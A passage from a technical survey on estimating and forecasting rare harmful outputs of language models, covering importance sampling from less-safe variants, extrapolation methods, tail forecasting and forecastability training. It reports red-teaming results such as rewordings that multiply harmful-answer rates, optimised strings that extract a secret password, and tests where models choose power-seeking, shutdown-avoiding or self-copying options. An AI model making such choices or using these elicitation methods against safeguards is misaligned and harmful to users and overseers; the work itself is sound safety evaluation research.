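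The reply in the discussion was that the gap between a single forward pass and long reasoning is probably not that bad. Estimating rare events for a single forward pass is already likely to be very hard and to require a way of reasoning about the concepts the model uses, and long reasoning would require something similar.

This may be right, but existing methods are far from handling either case. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs 100,000 layers of computation, while the fourth-order version of cumulant propagation did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. The model also uses the same weights for every token. Neyman and colleagues expect this repetition to make estimation much harder even with random weights, because complex structure is far more likely to arise by chance when a network reuses its weights.

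## How likely is a given prompt to produce a harmful answer?

Layer-by-layer calculation is far from practical for a full-length answer, but testers can already sample whole answers from real language models and reweight them. For a fixed prompt, the only randomness is in how the model samples its answer. Testers then estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the target behaviour.

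Importance sampling suits answers better than real users' prompts in one respect. A language model computes the probability of every token it writes, so a tester who can read those probabilities can calculate the importance weights exactly. The main difficulty is the length of the answers.

### Why long answers are hard

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and Q(y) the probability under the proposal distribution. Both are products over the answer's L tokens, so the importance weight is also a product:

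w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) = [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] × [P(y₂ | y₁)/Q(y₂ | y₁)] × … × [P(y_L | y₁…y_(L−1))/Q(y_L | y₁…y_(L−1))].

The length of the prompt doesn't matter, as Yang and colleagues point out, because only generated tokens add factors to the product.

Small differences between two models' token probabilities can compound into a large difference in the probability of a whole answer. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two models' token probabilities typically differ by about 20%. Over 200 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has variance 200 × 0.2² = 8. If that logarithm is Gaussian with variance σ², the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−σ²) of the actual one. Here the fraction is e⁻⁸, or about 1 effective sample for every 3,000 drawn.

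| Tokens in the answer | Variance of the log-weight | Share of samples that effectively count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 in 3 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 200 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Small weights do no harm if they are equal, since the ideal proposal gives every hit a weight of exactly p. Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error with the formula

relative variance per draw = (1 − r)/r + V/r.

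Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are hits, and V is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean. If half of the answers are hits with equal weights, 100 draws give a relative error of 10%. If the hits' weights vary as much as in the 200-token row, V is about 3,000 and the same precision takes about 600,000 draws. Naive sampling would need a million draws at p = 10⁻⁴, so this proposal would offer little benefit there. But at p = 10⁻⁹, naive sampling would need over 100,000 times as many draws as the proposal.

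A smaller run would usually give too low an estimate. In the 200-token example, about 1 in 430 hits accounts for half of the total, and most runs with 100 hits would include none of these.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the model as the proposal distribution. A variant that departs further from the original produces more harmful answers, but its importance weights vary more. They therefore make two adjustments that bring the proposal closer to the original model.

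One way to limit the weights is to mix the two models. At each token, the proposal takes a weighted average of their probabilities, giving the original model a share *a*. The ratio of the original's probability to the proposal's then can't exceed 1/*a* at any token, which is 10 if *a* is 0.1. But an answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so a long answer can still have an enormous weight.

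The other adjustment is switching, in which the variant writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest, so every ratio after the switch is exactly 1. In the 200-token example, switching after 20 tokens would cut the variance of the log-weight from 8 to 0.8, and the effective sample size would be 45% of the number drawn. Switching helps most when the opening words largely decide whether the answer is harmful, which seems plausible for refusals. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model's refusal begins "I can't provide" and the same model's harmful answer to the same request begins "I can provide".

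They use 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the variant, the mixing share and the switching point from a grid. They pick the combination closest in KL divergence to the ideal proposal, which they estimate from weighted hits, and use it for all the requests. On every model they tested, this combination gave a lower error than variants of other strengths.

The comparison of one greedy answer with 10,000 sampled answers used five open models and 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. A separate model trained for the purpose judged the answers. The 10,000 sampled answers also provide the reference values for testing the method.

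| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000.

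The estimates generally agreed with the reference values with 1,000 samples per request from the proposal. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They found similar savings for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

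The evidence is weaker at the lowest probabilities. At p = 10⁻⁴, a reference run of 10,000 answers contains one hit on average, so the relative error of its estimate is about 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference run had no hits. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a hit in the run, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The results are therefore good evidence of accuracy at probabilities of around 10⁻³ and above, but little evidence of accuracy at much smaller ones.

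Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Their formula also covers reasoning models, but the weight then includes a ratio for every reasoning token, which could add thousands of factors. Switching early would also help less if the late part of the reasoning determines how the model responds. For conversations with several turns, the tester would also need a simulated user.

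### Small changes in wording

An estimate that takes little compute lets a tester compare many versions of a prompt. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to rewrite each of the 313 requests in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, and Grok-3 refused for four of them. The rewrites generally kept the meaning, but the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

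For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite, about 200,000 times higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28.

Part of such a gap could come from errors in the estimates. The figure for the worst rewrite may be too high because it is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, and the figure for the original wording may be too low if the proposal missed the main ways of producing a harmful answer. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small for any practical reference run to check. But naive sampling supports the general finding. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 new answers per prompt for 100 of the requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites produced at least one harmful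 answer. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A low elicitation probability for one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence about that request in general. A tester needs estimates for many wordings before trying to forecast how the model will behave in deployment.

### Building the proposal in many small steps

Angell and colleagues need some hits to choose their proposal, and at p = 10⁻⁹ a tester may have none. Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, can start without any. The proposal begins as a copy of the original model and changes a little in each of 300 rounds. Each round draws 128 answers from the current proposal and moves it to increase

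surrogate score − λ × departure from the original model.

The surrogate is a score that changes smoothly and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is a certain word appearing in the answer, the surrogate is that word's log-probability averaged over all positions. The departure is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over the answer. After the last round, the proposal stays fixed, and a fresh set of answers gives the importance sampling estimate.

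Repeating the step makes the event common enough to study. For one word with p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, only about one batch in 540,000 from the original model would contain a hit. After training, 26% of the proposal's answers were hits, and the estimate of p was 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

The hits in later batches also show whether the proposal is concentrating on a few easy answers. The algorithm raises λ when the observed weights vary more than the target and lowers it when they vary less. When λ was fixed too low, the proposal collapsed onto a few kinds of answer and the estimates were far too low, while fixing it too high kept hits rare. Measuring the proposal's departure from the original model on that model's own answers didn't work either, because those answers almost never contained the event.

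Repetition alone isn't enough. Yang and colleagues also ran 300 rounds of a classical cross-entropy method, which reinforces the best answers seen so far, but this increased the frequency of three test words less than tenfold.

Iterative Unalignment was tested on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a single word or word fragment, because these have accurate reference values. For each sampled answer, the reference method adds up the probability that the model gives the word at each position until it first appears. Every answer therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the word never appears in it. With about a million answers, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹. Naive sampling, which counts the answers that contain the word, would need over 4 trillion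 answers for that precision.

The table gives the number of samples needed on GPT-2 for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The first two rows are averages over ten words. The last column includes the samples used to train the proposal.

| Event | True probability | Naive sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Overall saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
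| One word within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

Training the proposal is worthwhile only for rare events. The gains are also smaller when an event can happen in several ways, because the proposal has to cover all of them. On Gemma-2, a single word appearing within 10 tokens took 1,445 samples on average, about four times as many as on GPT-2.

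These are the best-checked results for very rare answers, but the longest answers had only 50 tokens, and the events had obvious surrogates, which harmfulness lacks. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition for the event as the surrogate. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could reward the delete command alone. A surrogate that includes harmless cases only wastes samples, but one that misses some kinds of failure can make the estimate far too low. In a preliminary test, the error grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

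### Extrapolating from a series of interpolated models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, avoid importance weights altogether. They also start with a less safe variant, but use it to create a series of models in between. At each token, they combine the two models' logits:

logits(α) = α × original logits + (1 − α) × variant logits.

At α = 0 this gives the variant, and at α = 1 the original. Pernice and Aranguri observed that as α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below about 50%. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, has four steps:

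1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers each time, until at least half of them are harmful.
2. Move back towards α = 1, sampling up to 100 answers at each value, until none are harmful.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate.
4. Extend the line to α = 1 and report the probability there.

For example, suppose 30% of answers are harmful at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.5. The rate falls tenfold for each increase of 0.1, so the line gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 1. The forecast is sensitive to sampling error. If 5 answers in 100 had been harmful at α = 0.5 instead of 3, a line fitted at the same two values of α would give 6 × 10⁻⁶, about 21 times higher. Measuring the rate at more values of α reduces this error.

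Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They kept only prompts that produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts, then separated those that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher estimate to a random prompt from the first group than to one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and also beat importance sampling.

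This score measures how well a method sorts prompts, not how accurate its probabilities are. Estimates that were all 100 times too high would score just as well as accurate ones. The importance sampling baseline drew whole answers from the variant, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The result therefore shows that extrapolation sorts prompts better than a simple form of importance sampling, but not how it compares with a tuned form.

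The straight line is an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it may not hold in other settings. Suppose the model in the example above can also fail in a second way, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ at every α. At α = 0.5, this adds 0.001 percentage points to a rate of 3%, too little to notice in 100 answers. At α = 1, it accounts for nearly all the failures, and the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is about 34 times too low. A behaviour that the original model has and the variant lacks would be even harder to predict this way.

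The method does have a practical advantage for complex tests, because it needs only a pass or fail result from each run. Long answers therefore don't cause the problem that they cause for importance weights. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to whole evaluations, such as a conversation with several turns or an automated search for jailbreaks.

### Tilting the distribution of whole answers

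The physicists behind *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* use a different kind of proposal. They give each whole answer y a score s(y) and sample from tilted distributions, which favour high or low scores:

P_b(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(b · s(y)).

MHIS applies the same kind of tilt to prompts. A positive b favours high scores, a negative b favours low ones, and b = 0 gives the original model. To sample from a tilted distribution, the algorithm takes an answer, cuts it at a random position and has the original model rewrite the rest. It accepts the new answer with probability exp(b × change in score), capped at 1. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so a tester can apply it without seeing them, provided the model can continue a partly written answer.

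Samples from several values of b have to be combined into one estimate. For this, the physicists use the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from computational chemistry that treats all the samples as draws from one mixture. The weight of an answer is

w(y) = 1 / Σ_k [a_k · exp(b_k · s(y)) / Z_k],

where a_k is the share of samples drawn with tilt b_k and Z_k is that distribution's unknown normalising constant. The method finds all the constants together by solving a set of equations, which works only if neighbouring distributions overlap. The weight depends on the score alone, so no long product of token ratios appears. The difficulty moves to the random walk, which has to explore the answers thoroughly.

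The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. From one 16-token opening about a rhinoceros, it wrote continuations of 100 tokens. The physicists studied two scores. One was the log-probability of the continuation. The other was the automated readability index,

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

which estimates how advanced a reader must be to follow a text. They capped it at 15, slightly above university level.

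One experiment compared 4.2 million ordinary samples with a similar amount of computation spent mostly on tilted samples. The tilted samples recovered parts of both distributions orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could reach. In the readability distribution, these parts included scores beyond the range of the training stories.

The physicists measured the uncertainty by resampling whole random walks 100 times and repeating the analysis each time. In the tails, the resulting 96% intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimate, than those from ordinary sampling. They also redid the analysis with only the first half of each walk. Most estimates changed little, but some in the far tails changed by nearly their full value, so the physicists trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. They concluded that longer walks would probably help more than additional ones.

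The answers with the highest readability scores were mostly nonsense, such as a character's name followed by "ru" repeated dozens of times. A long string without spaces counts as a very long word, and once such repetition starts, the model gives it a high probability. Walks with a strong tilt often got stuck in these texts. Outputs in the tail of a score can therefore be quite different from the behaviour a tester had in mind.

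A yes-or-no event such as "the answer is harmful" has no intermediate scores to guide a walk, so the physicists suggest tilting on a smoother substitute, such as the number of suspicious words. Yang and colleagues did this in their test of the method, using a word's average log-probability as the score. Their estimates were good at p = 6 × 10⁻⁴ and about a third too low at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For words rarer than about 10⁻⁵, the walks found no hits, and standard convergence checks can look satisfactory even then. Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every event, so tuning might extend the range somewhat.

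The walk rarely changes the start of an answer, which is part of the problem. In a 100-token answer, only about 1 cut in 100 replaces the first token. Such a cut also discards everything that gave the old answer its extreme score, so the algorithm will probably reject the new answer. This could be a serious weakness for harmful requests if the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer.

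### Scoring answers before they are finished

An earlier method, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), also guides the sampling while the model is still writing. The model writes many answers in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, a learned "twist function" scores every partial answer by how promising it is, and the algorithm copies the promising ones and drops the others. This resembles multilevel splitting, with positions in the answer in place of thresholds.

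Each round also updates the importance weights. When the target is a yes-or-no event, multiplying the average weights from all the rounds gives an unbiased estimate of p. Poor twist functions make this estimate noisier but don't bias it. The ideal twist function would give the probability that a partial answer will end up showing the behaviour. For an empty answer, that probability is p, so learning the function perfectly would give p directly.

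Zhao and colleagues also developed a check on accuracy. On average, their algorithm gives a lower bound for log p, and a tester who has a genuine sample of the target behaviour can also compute an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the sampling is working well. For a very rare behaviour, however, a tester may have no genuine sample.

Yang and colleagues raise a similar objection to learning the twist functions, since the training relies on examples of the event. They tested a variant that needs no examples and scores partial answers by looking two tokens ahead. On ten word events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average slightly less efficient than naive sampling, because copying promising partial answers had filled the sample with continuations of a few openings. Since the variant used no learned twist functions, the result doesn't show how well the original method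 would do if examples were available.

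## Can a small test forecast the worst query of a large deployment?

Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, but a few have much larger ones, so the worst query in a large deployment is usually worse than the worst in a small test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. A tester can therefore measure the highest probabilities among 1,000 queries and extrapolate to 100,000, even if the model answered all 1,000 safely.

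Extrapolation may also be safer than the alternatives. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting work by producing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe.

### Scoring each query

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test query, including those that produce a harmful answer once in a billion attempts. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid sampling by choosing one specific harmful sentence as the target behaviour. A single pass through the model gives the sentence's exact probability. If a sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 1% each, its probability is 10⁻²⁰, and computing this takes no more work than for a likely sentence of the same length.

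The probability of one specific harmful sentence doesn't count harmful answers in different words, so Jones and colleagues also use two other measures. One is the probability of a single keyword, such as the name of an ingredient, after the start of the harmful sentence. This is just as quick to compute, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The other is the fraction of sampled answers that contain the keyword, which is closest to what a tester wants to know but takes far more computation.

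They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

As p rises from 0 to 1, −ln p falls from infinity to 0 and ψ rises from minus infinity to infinity. Extrapolating a straight line in ψ therefore never gives a probability above 1, but extrapolating one in ln p can. If −ln p were 12 for the worst of 1,000 queries and 9 for the worst of 10,000, subtracting 3 for each further factor of ten would give a probability of exactly 1 at 10 million queries and above 1 beyond that.

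### Why the highest scores might lie on a line

Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample behaves as the sample grows, roughly as the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem implies that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches one of three distributions. Very heavy tails lead to the Fréchet distribution, many distributions with a fixed upper limit lead to the reversed Weibull, and exponential, Gaussian and many other tails lead to the Gumbel.

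If the maximum has a Gumbel distribution, then

Pr[maximum ≤ x] = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. Far above μ, the chance of exceeding x is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues assume that individual queries follow the same pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

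with a negative slope a. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score by about the same amount.

They have no proof that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel case, but they offer an analogy with training. A language model's loss, the average of −ln p over the correct text, falls roughly as a power of the computation used in training. Taking the worst of n queries is a crude optimisation with n steps, so −ln p for the worst query might also fall as a power of n. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but the experiments have to justify using it.

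The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the logarithm of the tail probability follows a straight line over the range where the method extrapolates. For Gaussian scores, which belong to the Gumbel case, it follows a curve that gets steeper as the score rises. One standard Gaussian draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, and one in 10,000 exceeds 3.72. A straight line through these points gives a one-in-a-million value of 4.98, which is too high. The true value is 4.75, and only about one draw in 3 million exceeds 4.98. If the tail were heavier than an exponential, the forecast would be too low.

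### Fitting and extending the line

The procedure, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from D and compute the score ψ of each.
2. Keep the ten highest scores.
3. Estimate the share of all queries that score above each of them. For the i-th highest, Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a published plot that this share is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a and b by least squares, regressing the logarithm of these shares on the scores.
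5. To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

With 1,000 test queries, the ten points run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast for 100,000 queries.

Because ψ is a logarithm, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies −ln p by a fixed factor. If −ln p for the worst query is 12 at 1,000 queries and 9 at 10,000, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75.

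| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |

The forecast depends heavily on the measured values. A −ln p of 9.5 at 10,000 queries would have given a forecast of 0.26% for a million queries, and 8.5 would have given 1.4%.

### Worst query, frequency and total risk

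Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is 0.63% for a million queries.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. The tester finds it by starting from τ and using the line to read off the number of queries needed to reach it. In the example, −ln p has to fall from 12 to 4.6 for the probability to reach 1%, which takes about 2 million queries, so the behaviour frequency for τ = 1% is about one in 2 million. For τ = 50%, it is about one in 8 trillion.

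The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the line for the top 1/m of queries and the measured values for the rest. In the example, if the line also describes the less extreme queries, the aggregate risk for a million queries is about 9%. This is around 14 times the worst-query risk, because thousands of queries with smaller probabilities add to the total. In their experiments, too, the aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was likely to produce the harmful answer.

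### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the keyword, then computed elicitation probabilities for four Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

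For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian to all the test scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
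| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues highlight a better result for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the baseline's in 72%, and forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

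The behaviour-frequency tests used keyword probabilities and included only thresholds that fewer than 1 in m queries exceeded. Much of the remaining error came from which queries happened to be in the test. Averaging forecasts from many test sets on a log scale cut the error from 0.8 to 0.4. The baseline barely improved, which suggests its errors came mostly from assuming the wrong shape for the distribution.

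These results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harmful answers were especially rare, and counted those that contained the keyword. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 to 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest value in the test. When some deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, 75% of the forecasts were above 50%.

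That is the most realistic of these tests and its results are good, but it covered only cases where harmful answers were common enough to count in a few hundred samples. For rarer behaviours, a tester would need a better way to estimate the probability that each query produces them, and Angell and colleagues have tried their importance sampling method for this. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests to the test and the other 70% to the deployment, and concluded that the estimates can model the risk of unseen queries. This was an easy forecast, because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test and nearly every request had paraphrases in both. Parulekar and Liu suggest using estimates from GA-AMLS in the same way. As tested, however, GA-AMLS estimates a probability over random prompts, and the forecast needs a separate probability for each prompt.

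### Misaligned choices and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether ordinary instructions from developers might lead a model to make misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical assistant. The model being tested then answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned option.

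The method's average absolute error for the worst system prompt was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast would be most useful. In those cases, the error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. The method was much better than the baseline at forecasting how often system prompts would cross 50%, with an average error of about 1 order of magnitude compared with 4. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model acts on open-ended tasks.

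Another experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attack queries or an expensive one write fewer. Jones and colleagues took 100 to 1,000 queries each from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and forecast which model's queries would reach the higher elicitation probability if Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecast picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

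That is a modest improvement overall, although many of the wrong choices made little difference because the two options were nearly equal. Jones and colleagues noticed that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that this error grew as they extrapolated further.

### The error that remains when the line is right

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why forecasts can be too high even if the true tail is perfectly straight. The tester treats the highest of 1,000 scores as coming from about a one-in-1,000 query, but by chance it may come from a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 query. These errors don't cancel, because on average the highest scores lie further out in the tail than their assigned positions, which makes the line rise too fast.

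With ten points and a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast is too high, matching a deployment with about 4.6 times as many queries. For a thousandfold extrapolation, it matches one with 9.6 times as many. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias exactly when the tail is straight, either by changing the positions assigned to the points or by reading the line at a slightly different point.

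No correction removes the random scatter. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for a twentyfold extrapolation from ten points, even the best forecast of this general type has a typical error equivalent to misjudging the number of queries by a factor of nearly ten. In the example above, a tenfold misjudgement would change the forecast for a million queries from 0.6% to either 0.1% or 2%.

Fitting the line to more points reduces the scatter, but in a test of fixed size, the extra points come from less extreme queries, which may not follow the line. Measuring more queries avoids this trade-off but takes more computation.

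Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would be far too expensive. Their argument that a billion would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot seems optimistic. The line is fitted to the ten highest of 1,000 scores, whose tail probabilities span one order of magnitude, from one in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for a billion queries extends that line by six times its own length.

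### A kind of query that the test lacks

A larger error can arise when the most dangerous queries form a separate group. Suppose one query in 50,000 in the example uses a trick that gives it an elicitation probability of 50%. A test of 10,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query. The ten highest scores could then lie on a perfect line, and the forecast for a million queries would still be 0.63%. The deployment would contain about 20 queries that use the trick, and about ten of them would produce harmful answers.

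The tester would see no warning in the test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict how the model will behave on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

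Jones and colleagues, by contrast, reported slight overestimates. The difference may arise because they generated all the queries about a substance from one set of instructions, so the queries probably resembled each other. Real users write about many subjects in many styles, which makes a rare kind of prompt or a tail that bends upwards more likely.

### Training the model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They call this forecastability training, and each step works as follows:

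1. Split a large set of training inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the test set and use it to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set.
3. Compute the squared error of the forecast and adjust the model's weights by gradient descent to reduce it.

A model could also make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its test scores when the forecast is too low. In a trial with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the part of each gradient that would raise an input's risk score. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

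In the first experiment, a password game, the system prompt gave a secret password to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and told the model never to reveal it. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. About 0.3% of prompts ended in a string of tokens that an automated search had optimised to extract the password, so most tests contained none of these and most deployments contained a few.

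The second experiment used a small network that navigates a grid while avoiding traps. The risk score was the expected shortfall from the best possible result. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, and the rest contained none. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts.

| Method | Password game | Grid navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability training | 60 | 14 |
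| Forecastability training, then adjusting the forecast | 75 | 52 |
| Training directly for lower risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training directly for lower risk, then adjusting the forecast | below 6 | 26 |
| Adjusting the forecast only | below 6 | 6 |

The adjustment rescales and shifts the forecasts to fit the training data. An earlier version of the paper reported an improvement factor of about 16 for direct risk training in the password game, because the code mistakenly used a different formula for the positions of the test scores. The improvement factors apply to squared errors, so a factor of 60 means the error itself is about eight times smaller.

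In the password game, both forecastability training and direct risk training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. After a drop that large, a precise forecast of the remaining risk has little practical value.

A gentler version of the training tests the idea better. It keeps risk scores close to their original values and limits how much training can squeeze the highest scores together, because squeezing them would shrink the forecast error without straightening the tail. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so errors roughly halved. The forecast improved for every new password and for 33 of the 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. The main method had failed in its first runs on WildChat, where it ruined the models' replies.

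A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so a trained model could reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of two 4-billion-parameter models, the original and the trained one. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none.

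Training needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it saves effort mainly when a developer has to make many later forecasts from small tests. It also needs examples of the rare inputs, which the training sets in both main experiments included. The new passwords and layouts came with the same kinds of rare input, so the results don't show that training would make a model predictable on a kind of attack missing from the training set.

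### When users change

Like the rule of three, the forecast applies only to queries from D, and a small change in the distribution can make it badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. If one query in a million becomes a new kind of attack, the average query hardly changes, but a deployment of a billion queries will contain about a thousand of them.

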